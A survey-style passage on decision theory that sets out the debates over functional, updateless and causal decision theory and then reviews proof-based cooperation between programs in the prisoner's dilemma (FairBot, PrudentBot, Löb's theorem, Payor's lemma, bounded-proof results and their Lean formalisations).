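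MacAskill objects that the 2017 paper uses several measures without choosing one. The authors sometimes ask how agents who follow FDT fare in general, sometimes how they would do on average if they faced a problem repeatedly, and sometimes who does better "in expectation", without saying when to take the expectation. They also let an agent accept a bad result in her actual situation for the sake of good results in situations she isn't in.

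Yudkowsky and Soares argue for judging a decision theory by what it does for the people who follow it. They say everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her in case she believed them. MacAskill replies that the best theory for his daughter depends on the world she lives in. If long-dead predictors had filled her boxes and he knew what was in them, he would hope she followed CDT. In a world that burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else. He adds that nobody could do the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so the procedure that brings people the most utility is probably a collection of rules of thumb.

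This is a good objection to the argument about the daughter, but FDT has another advantage that is harder to dismiss. Demski observes that CDT and EDT do not recommend themselves. In many of the paper's problems, a follower of either would choose FDT if she could pick a decision procedure for later use, while a follower of FDT would keep her own. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a theory can be right if it advises people to abandon it as soon as possible. The causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that it can, and think this kind of inconsistency over time is rational. FDT's own stability is also unproven. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that, as far as they know, it is stable in fair problems.

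### A version that can be proved

Demski concedes that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" by not describing even a simple setting with an exact definition of fairness. As such a setting, he proposes the single-player extensive-form game, a tree whose branches represent chance events and the player's moves. Some points in the tree look the same to the player, so a strategy gives one action for each group of points she can't tell apart. The tree can represent a predictor's simulation of the player as another point at which she moves. It cannot represent a reward for following a particular theory, so Demski thinks a separate definition of fairness is unnecessary.

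In such a game, each strategy has an expected utility calculated from the prior probabilities of the chance events. UDT picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, so it is optimal by this measure. Followers of CDT also require the strategy to be best from each later point in the game onwards. The two rules lead to different choices in Bomb, a case of MacAskill's described below.

The proof is sound and, like Yudkowsky's argument about Gloria, follows almost immediately from the definitions. It concerns UDT, and applies to FDT only where the two theories recommend the same thing. Where they differ, Demski mostly does not endorse the claim that FDT does better. He also says that the setting leaves out multiplayer games and logical uncertainty, which the 2017 paper focused on. Researchers have proved other optimality theorems about modal agents, each with its own assumptions.

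MacAskill doubts that prior expected utility is a sensible measure. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that if you went by your prior, you would have to choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski's answer is convincing. Say you began 60% confident that you would prefer avocado, and the sandwich you prefer is worth 10 to you and the other nothing. The policy "always avocado" is worth 6 by your prior, but "whichever I turn out to like" is worth 10. You judge the policy by your old beliefs, but the policy can use everything you have learned. In ordinary cases this gives the same choice as updating. The choices differ only when someone responds to what you would do in circumstances you may never meet.

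### Bomb

MacAskill built a case of that kind to be as hard as possible for FDT. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, and if you take that box, you will slowly burn to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you. If the simulation took the right box, she put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise she left it empty. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your behaviour again.

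MacAskill says that under FDT you should take the left box. If your algorithm's output were "left", the simulation's would almost certainly have been "left" too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. He thinks this is worse than the strangest recommendations of CDT or EDT. Taking the left box violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain of her situation and of each action's payoff should choose the action with the highest payoff.

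FDT advises taking the left box because being disposed to take it has a lower expected cost than being disposed to take the right box, as long as you value your life at less than about $10²⁶. Someone disposed to take the left box dies with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴ and otherwise pays nothing, while someone disposed to take the right box pays $100 almost every time. FDT does better than CDT by this measure, but MacAskill could accept that without changing his mind, because his principle applies to someone who can already see the bomb.

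Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then calls the bet irrational. He also thinks the description of a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. As Bomb is described, people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb. But the comparison is imperfect, because the gambler has nothing left to decide when he complains, while the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box.

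Another commenter noticed that the case does not specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box, so a real bomb can only be the predictor's mistake. Your choice on seeing a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, and UDT recommends taking the right box, as MacAskill does. Their recommendations differ only if the simulation also sees a bomb, in which case you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the real person.

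Someone who cares only about herself might then reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation, and that the left box will burn her if she is real, so she should take the right one. UDT cannot represent this reasoning, because it assigns utilities to histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". The commenter concluded that this version of Bomb counts against UDT as a theory for people, who plausibly have such values, though an AI need not be built with them. One reply was that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes. The commenter answered that she had not done so, and did not know how to rebut her reasoning unless this kind of selfishness could be shown to be a mistake. So the dispute over Bomb is partly about what people should care about and partly about whether to judge a choice from before or after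 the agent sees the bomb, neither of which is a mathematical question.

### Procreation

Schwarz's main counterexample, which involves no predictor, concerns a man deciding whether to have a child. He knows that it would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant probability that the man would never have been born. So FDT recommends that he have a child.

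To use invented numbers, suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable life at 60 and not existing at 0, and thinks it 50% likely that his father followed FDT. If FDT recommended having a child, he would get 60. If it recommended against, he would have an even chance of 100 or 0, which is worth 50. He therefore has the child and gets 60. A follower of CDT in his place knows that he already exists, so he stays childless and gets 100.

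A reader called artifax replied that the case contradicts itself. If each of the man's ancestors followed the same reasoning, the line must go back to someone who had no such father. That ancestor had no reason to make himself miserable, so he had no children and none of his descendants exist. This objection works only if every ancestor certainly followed FDT. Schwarz answered that he had not meant the case that way, and that his claim was probabilistic and only about the father.

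Artifax also replied that if the father only probably made the same choice, following FDT makes the man more likely to exist, so FDT still comes out ahead. Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which it does. With the numbers above, which theory does better depends on who is counted. Among men who exist and face the choice, followers of CDT get 100 and followers of FDT get 60. If the comparison also includes sons who are never born and scores them at zero, FDT can do better, since a man whose father followed it gets 60 instead of nothing. Whether never being born should count as a loss is a question about values, and a theorem ranking the two theories would have to assume an answer.

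If Procreation is unfair because its outcome depends on the father's behaviour and not the man's, then the twin prisoner's dilemma is unfair too, because its outcome depends on the twin's behaviour in the same way. A defender of FDT who counts the twin's choice as the agent's own because they share a decision function should count the father's choice as the man's for the same reason. The defender would need another reason to exclude Procreation, or could accept that it is fair and that the man should have the child.

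### When two processes run the same algorithm

All these calculations assume that we can tell whether a predictor, a twin or a father runs the agent's algorithm. MacAskill argues that this often has no definite answer. His example is a foreign calculator that works like ours but displays every answer with the opposite sign. Given 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. It may add the numbers and then reverse the sign, in which case it runs a different algorithm from ours. Or people in that country may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case the two machines run the same algorithm. The calculator's inner workings don't settle which description is right. Similarly, he argues, whether a predictor has run your algorithm depends on how one chooses to interpret her simulation, so FDT's advice depends on that choice too.

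Most accounts of computation in physical systems imply that almost any complicated process runs many algorithms at once, which makes the problem worse. If some part of the US economy had the same structure as the agent's reasoning, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

Demski accepts that this is a major obstacle and that a successful theory must avoid the result about the economy. But he thinks others need facts about computation too. If an organism's suffering consists in the computations it carries out, for instance, there must be a fact about which computations those are. This argument will persuade only people who already hold a computational view of the mind. He also suggests that the links an agent draws between her choice and other events may be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are. That would make FDT usable, but it could then recommend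 different choices to two reasonable people facing the same predictor.

MacAskill makes a related objection, that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose a physical process gives people a tendency to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the process is gradually made more like a person who studies the agent and fills the box accordingly, at some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice to one box. Demski replies that any theory that maximises expected utility has such thresholds. If one action is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse the recommendation. CDT's advice can also flip when the agent's confidence in one causal structure over another shifts slightly. This is a good answer to the complaint about jumps, but it leaves open where FDT's threshold lies.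 These are technical and philosophical questions that people could answer without first agreeing about what is worth wanting.

### Doing well without following FDT

Even if followers of FDT did better over a lifetime, Schwarz would not conclude that the theory was right, because followers of CDT can get many of the same benefits if they have different values. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins get five years in prison if they confess and one year if they stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one twin cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, silence means two years between them and confessing means ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a follower of CDT with these values can stay silent. Likewise, a blackmail victim who would rather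 ruin the blackmailer than give in can refuse to pay on causal grounds. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

MacAskill leaves the agent's values unchanged and uses what he calls global CDT, which evaluates acts and dispositions separately by their effects. If others can tell what kind of person you are, or you will meet them again, it is better to be someone who cooperates, but defecting against a twin may still be the right act. The success of people who follow FDT would then show that they have a good disposition, but not that each of their acts is rational.

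Demski was puzzled that someone who accepts this much can see no sense in which FDT achieves more utility. He argued that if we can evaluate anything by its effects, we can evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input, and in Bomb the best output is "left". He thinks that the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best acts. MacAskill accepts that the best disposition may produce an irrational act. Even a theorem showing that one disposition earns more could not settle whether the acts it produces are rational.

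## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code: from forum posts to a logic journal

Yudkowsky and Soares had no theorem behind their claims for functional decision theory, but several researchers in their circle have proved that certain computer programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where each program reads the other's source code before it acts. Economists had set up this game long before these proofs. Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, wrote the first proof in an unpublished draft. Six authors, including Yudkowsky, put it in a preprint in 2014, a workshop accepted a version of that preprint, and a logic journal published a stronger theorem in 2019.

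### Programs that recognise their own code

In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore imagined a game between computing machines that begins with an exchange of their full descriptions. He still thought it irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. R. Preston McAfee, in a 1984 paper, and J. V. Howard, in a 1988 article in *Theory and Decision*, each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot.

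Howard also explained the kind of argument that Hofstadter called superrationality by comparing rational players to good students who get the same answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares used a similar image of two calculators almost thirty years later.

Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its usual name in "Program Equilibrium", which *Games and Economic Behavior* published in 2004. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs that can read one another, so no player can gain by changing only her own program. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects against it, and that player gets at most 0. Tennenholtz also proved a more general "folk theorem". Roughly, players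 can reach any feasible combination of payoffs in a program equilibrium, provided each gets at least what she could secure against hostile opponents.

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Other writers date the whole subject from 2004, which leaves out both Howard and McAfee.

CliqueBot cooperates with very few programs. If two people write it with different conventions for encoding programs, their versions defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but then she has to do all the reasoning about which ones to trust. She could instead have her program simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

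### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. In the version that Barasz and colleagues study, the proof must be in Peano arithmetic. If everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. They in fact cooperate, which follows from Löb's theorem: if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, B the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and □ "Peano arithmetic proves".

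1. By the definition of FairBot, Peano arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. It therefore proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part. Peano arithmetic can verify this, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, it proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves A ∧ B.

There is therefore a proof that each FairBot cooperates, so both cooperate. If the two programs are identical, A and B are the same statement, and the definition gives □A → A directly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a preprint on learning agents, repeats this shorter proof in an appendix.

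The proof depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both include everything provable in some common system, Löb's theorem applies to that common system, and the common system can prove that both include it.

Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. FairBots cooperate with each other because they look for proofs of cooperation. In a 2022 preprint, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell discuss CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. A proof that they both defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

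A pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player could get 3 only by submitting a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, which is impossible.

FairBot, as described in the 2014 preprint, is unreliable as a program because it searches forever if there is no proof of cooperation. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false whether or not anyone finishes a search. They call this a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by saying that their tools have equally useful versions for proofs of limited length. They do not prove this, so it is a mistake to cite the preprint for a theorem about programs with limited resources.

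"Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem" appeared at a workshop on multi-agent interaction at the 2014 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It lists Patrick LaVictoire first, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes it as a version of the preprint with a different author order. Someone who wants a refereed source for the FairBot result can cite it, but it isn't a main-conference paper or independent confirmation of the preprint.

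### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues object to this apparent generosity, arguing that much of the world is like CooperateBot. Their example is someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital, but it did not. Formally, she and the virus are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus has cooperated, yet nobody would repay it by going out and infecting their friends.

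They therefore introduce PrudentBot, which cooperates if and only if both of these hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs that axiom when its opponent is FairBot, for example. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that no such proof exists also shows that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PrudentBot made both checks in Peano arithmetic, it could not even cooperate with itself.

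CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, and mutual cooperation between PrudentBot and each of them then follows from Löb's theorem, much as before. With the payoffs above, each row's program earns the following against each column's program.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
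| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that something like the check against DefectBot is necessary. They consider modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. Suppose a modal agent looks only at how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The agent cannot distinguish the two, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

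PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. The preprint also describes slower versions of FairBot, and claims that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with a slow enough version. It gives only a sketch of the proof, in a footnote explaining that the full proof had become too long for the section, so the claim should not be cited as having a published proof.

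### Critch's theorem for proofs of limited length

FairBot will always stop if it searches only proofs of up to k symbols and defects when it finds none. Two such programs might seem unable to cooperate, because the first would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on, and no short proof could contain the whole regress.

Slepnev and others on LessWrong thought that a version of Löb's theorem would get around this. One participant explained that this version needs two limits, one on the proof of P and one on the proof that provability implies truth. Another objected that a formal system might write proofs very inefficiently, so nobody could assume that proofs would stay short. The person who had made the argument agreed to state that assumption explicitly.

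Critch's "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents" (2016) gave a full proof with such assumptions. Critch, then a MIRI researcher, announced the result on his blog in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* and concluded there that infinite computing resources "are not to blame for the weirdness" of Löb's theorem.

The theorem concerns a statement φ[k] about a number k. Write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k symbols". In the form used by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, it runs:

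If, for some k₁, the system proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k > k₁, then there is a k₂ such that φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k > k₂.

Let φ[k] be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates. A single proof in the system covers every k, so the theorem's hypothesis holds. The theorem then implies that for all large enough k, φ[k] has a proof short enough for FairBot to find, so both copies cooperate.

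The proof can be short because a large number takes few symbols to write. One million has only seven digits, so a general argument about k hardly grows when someone applies it to k = 1,000,000, while the programs can search proofs a million symbols long. This is also why the theorem needs assumptions about the formal system. Critch makes four:

- The system can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k symbols.
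- It allows abbreviations.
- If a statement has a proof of length ℓ, the system can prove that fact in a length proportional to ℓ.

His second theorem covers programs that may differ. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within a certain limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit must grow with the length of the opponent's code, according to a function G. Two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and G grows fast enough. The theorem as stated above gives no value for k₂, so it doesn't guarantee that a program with any particular limit will cooperate.

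The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the 2016 preprint online in April 2019 under a new title, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, with a subtitle about a cooperation criterion. Because the title changed, readers can easily miss that this is the same paper. Citing only the preprint makes a refereed theorem look unrefereed, which is the reverse of the usual mistake.

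### Machine-checked proofs and a correction

Computers have checked much of this work. Two of the 2014 preprint's authors checked their results with a program they wrote to calculate how modal agents act against each other. Löb's theorem has a machine-checked proof in *Theory Loeb*, part of a library for the proof assistant Isabelle. In 2026 A. M. Berns released a library that formalises modal agents in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The library puts no limit on proof length.

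Duclaux and colleagues formalised the bounded theory in Lean. They fix a formal system, Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", and prove that two bounded FairBots cooperate. They call the program DupocBot, Critch's name for it, which stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They do not need all of Critch's assumptions. For example, they replace his fourth with a theorem about their own system, in which the proof that a proof exists can be much longer than the original, up to a polynomial of degree 16 in the original's length. That bound is small enough because the argument applies the theorem only to proofs far shorter than k.

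Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code. The kernel checks the proofs whoever wrote them, so this doesn't make them less reliable. But the kernel can't check whether a definition captures what its author meant. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that everything depends on, and a sceptical reader should check those, along with the logic library they build on.

They also found an error in the 2022 preprint by Critch, Dennis and Russell. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". According to the preprint, it cooperates with CooperateBot. To see why this is wrong, let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". The statement DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "p or q". If p has a proof, so does "p or q", so DIMCID defects and p is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p is therefore provable for every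 large enough k, and DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. The mistake concerns one example and does not affect Critch's journal theorem.

In the same paper, they settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which the 2022 preprint had listed as an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof about one program gives an equally long proof about the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every limit k in their formal system.

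Their results for PrudentBot are less tidy. A bounded PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot's search fails. This may take a longer proof than PrudentBot's limit allows. For example, a program could search proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. If it found one, it would cooperate, so it would have proved something false. It therefore finds none and defects, and the true statement that it defects has no proof within the limit.

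When PrudentBot uses the same limit on proof length for both checks, Duclaux and colleagues prove only that two PrudentBots cooperate if the necessary proof fits within the limit and defect otherwise. Showing that it fits would settle an open problem about how briefly a formal system can prove that it has no short contradictions. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues wrote that "with the right parameters" all their theorems would hold for bounded programs. The new result doesn't refute that, because PrudentBot could use a larger limit for its second check. But Critch's theorem doesn't cover PrudentBot, and it is a mistake to cite it as though it did.

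*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper listed on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a similar Lean library with nine programs and 45 theorems about how pairs of them play. Its authors proved the theorems by hand, and an automated system then re-proved 40 of them. They call theirs the first formalisation of proof-based games in Lean 4, while Duclaux and colleagues say theirs is, to their knowledge, the first for bounded resources. The projects look similar enough that a writer should check whether they are separate before counting them as two confirmations.

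### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation. His lemma is:

If a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

Critch explains it in words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and call the group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will. The lemma then applies to a group that cooperates whenever its members can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines:

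1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x says.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The lemma's proof uses only the first two of the three conditions on □ that Löb's theorem requires. It does not need the third, □P → □□P. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a forum post that applies the lemma to groups of agents, says the resulting proofs are also about three times shorter or simpler than those that use Löb's theorem.

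But the lemma does not give a simpler proof that FairBots cooperate, because FairBot's definition supplies only □x → x, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, and Payor's lemma requires a stronger one. Line 4 shows that any x that meets Payor's hypothesis also meets Löb's, so in Peano arithmetic the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem could not. The lemma is useful because it suggests different programs, which look for proofs of trustworthiness, and because it works in some systems where Löb's theorem fails. Payor described five related constructions in a follow-up post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023).

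Some researchers hope to extend the lemma to agents that reason with probabilities. The LessWrong wiki page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, presents such an extension only as a possibility.

No refereed publication of the lemma seems to exist. One reader of the post on groups thought academics should be able to cite the result, asked whether there was a version on arXiv, and supplied a second proof using possible worlds. Refereeing would add little to the lemma, since anyone who knows some modal logic can check its six-line proof in a few minutes. Claims about what the lemma means for real groups of agents need more scrutiny.

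### Programs that simulate each other

Refereed work on program equilibrium has continued without Löb's theorem. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018, in *Theory and Decision*) solved the problem of endless simulation. The paper's program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating. Every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.01, the chain contains 100 programs on average. The program also cooperates with DefectBot one time in a hundred, so it is very slightly exploitable.

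This program is much easier to build than one that searches for proofs, and it can handle opponents whose code is hard to interpret. The preprint *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that it can also form a cooperative equilibrium with a proof-based FairBot.

However, Oesterheld's approach does not generally work with three or more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which AAAI published in 2025. They prove a folk theorem for simulation-based programs that can all see the same random numbers. They also show that, without shared random numbers, such programs cannot produce every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

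Some results on modal agents in games other than the prisoner's dilemma exist only as forum posts. In matching pennies, one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that this game has no equilibrium when the players submit modal agents. Whatever mixture of agents one player uses, the other can find a reply that wins almost every time. The FairBot theorem therefore does not imply that proof-based programs find a stable outcome in every game.

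### Does this prove that followers of FDT cooperate?

None of these theorems proves that FDT agents cooperate. Barasz and colleagues wrote more than three years before the FDT preprint and do not mention the theory, and neither does Critch. In their 2014 preprint, Barasz and colleagues call the game analogous to Newcomb's problem and name Drescher's *Good and Real* among the alternatives to CDT and EDT that inspired them, but they do not derive their programs from a decision theory. The *Payor's Lemma* wiki page obscures this by describing cooperation between programs as "logical decision theory type stuff".

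FairBot follows a rule set by its programmer, whatever the payoffs. It has no probabilities, utilities, or graph of what depends on its decision. Its rule conflicts with FDT when it plays CooperateBot. CooperateBot would cooperate whatever FairBot's algorithm returned, so an FDT agent would defect and get 3, while FairBot cooperates and gets 2. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, as FDT recommends, but only because its designers added a test to produce that result.

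The theorems also give FDT no advantage over CDT. Suppose you follow CDT and your opponent has submitted FairBot. FairBot reads your code, so your choice of program causally affects what it does. You get 0 if you submit a program that defects against FairBot and 2 if you submit FairBot, so you submit FairBot. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the two theories disagree, your choice has no causal effect on what your twin does.

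Program equilibrium also doesn't determine which program a player should submit. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium too, since neither player can gain by switching alone. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a set of eight programs with the payoffs used here. In some, both players always cooperate and get 2 each, in others both always defect and get 0, and in a mixed equilibrium each gets 1.5 on average. They then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common, and every population they tried ended up cooperating. This suggests that cooperation may be more likely, at least among the programs they chose.

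This cooperation depends on programs having reliable access to each other's code. In a second set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about their opponents, measured by how much uncertainty about the opponent's identity it removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced the kind of opponent it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, no population settled on cooperation with 47% of the uncertainty removed, but all of them did with 48% removed. When programs required certainty, they cooperated only with full information. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, tries to remove the need for readable code by routing agents through a wrapper that binds them to what they announce.

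Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They write that the exchange of source code is artificial and that even the bounded programs might need impossibly long computations. They say their theorems show that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

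To prove that followers of FDT cooperate, someone would have to turn FDT into an exact program and then prove that two such programs cooperate. FairBot's designers could skip the first step because they wrote the condition for cooperating directly into the program.

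## Optimality theorems for updateless agents

Researchers have written updateless decision theory (UDT) as exact programs and proved that some of these programs get the best available outcome in a defined class of problems. These proofs are the closest this literature comes to showing that a theory of this family is best. Most of them appeared in forum posts and technical reports between 2011 and 2015, and they do not cover fallible predictors or most problems with a second agent.

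### Optimality by definition

The simplest result generalizes Demski's argument about single-player games. UDT 1.1 adopts a policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior. If outcomes depend on the agent only through her policy, no agent with a different policy has a higher expected utility under that prior.

Soares and Fallenstein give a similar argument in "Toward Idealized Decision Theory". An agent who updates on what she sees and then picks the act that looks best is still following some policy, so the best policy is at least as good as hers. They conclude that agents who choose policies do better whenever the two methods lead to different choices.

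This is true if "better" means better by the prior. But a follower of CDT has an equally short proof for her own theory. After making an observation, she picks the act with the highest causal expected utility, so no other act scores higher by that measure. The ranking depends on the point of evaluation, as it does in Parfit's hitchhiker. The inequality therefore puts UDT above CDT only for someone who already accepts the prior as the standard, and it doesn't show that the prior is accurate.

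One response is that the theories don't really compete, because UDT is about the best policy while CDT and EDT are about the best act. The LessWrong post *coherent care* attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann but rejects it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, considers whether success can decide between theories. He grants that followers of EDT tend to end up far richer in Newcomb's problem, but denies that this vindicates EDT, because their success does not generalise. A theorem could answer that objection only if it covered a wide class of problems.

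### Would a follower of CDT convert?

A defender of UDT could avoid the dispute about measures by showing that a follower of CDT would switch to UDT by her own standard. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the CDT follower would switch only partially.

In one thought experiment, a program follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite itself. It is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, a rewrite has no causal effect on the copy, so CDT recommends defecting. A CDT program therefore rewrites itself to do well in problems that begin after the rewrite, but it still does badly in problems that began earlier.

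An opponent can exploit this if he has the program's original code. In the paper's "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher with that code can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides. If it committed to refusing, he could predict this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a program that follows CDT treats his prediction as causally independent of anything it does now. If it is sure that he will blackmail it anyway, refusing looks $50 million worse than paying, so it would pay up to $49 million to avoid making the commitment.

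This argument is informal, but it seems right about what CDT recommends. Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that followers of CDT would choose to imitate a timeless agent. The argument narrows that claim, since they would do so only where the change could still causally affect a prediction.

Choosing policies isn't enough to solve retro blackmail. A CDT agent who chose whole policies would still pay, because her choice has no causal effect on a prediction based on old code. When a UDT agent considers a different output, she also supposes that her algorithm gives that output everywhere it runs. To prove anything about such an agent, researchers needed to define that supposition exactly, and one approach used formal proofs.

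### An agent that searches for proofs

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) treats both the agent and the world as programs. He credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The world, U, runs the agent, A, and A can read the source code of both. A also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof of a statement stops only if there is one, so A can use the oracle to check whether a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, proves that statement.

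In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to decide whether to fill box B and again to find out which boxes A takes. A works as follows:

1. If S proves that A does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A takes a, then U pays u". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

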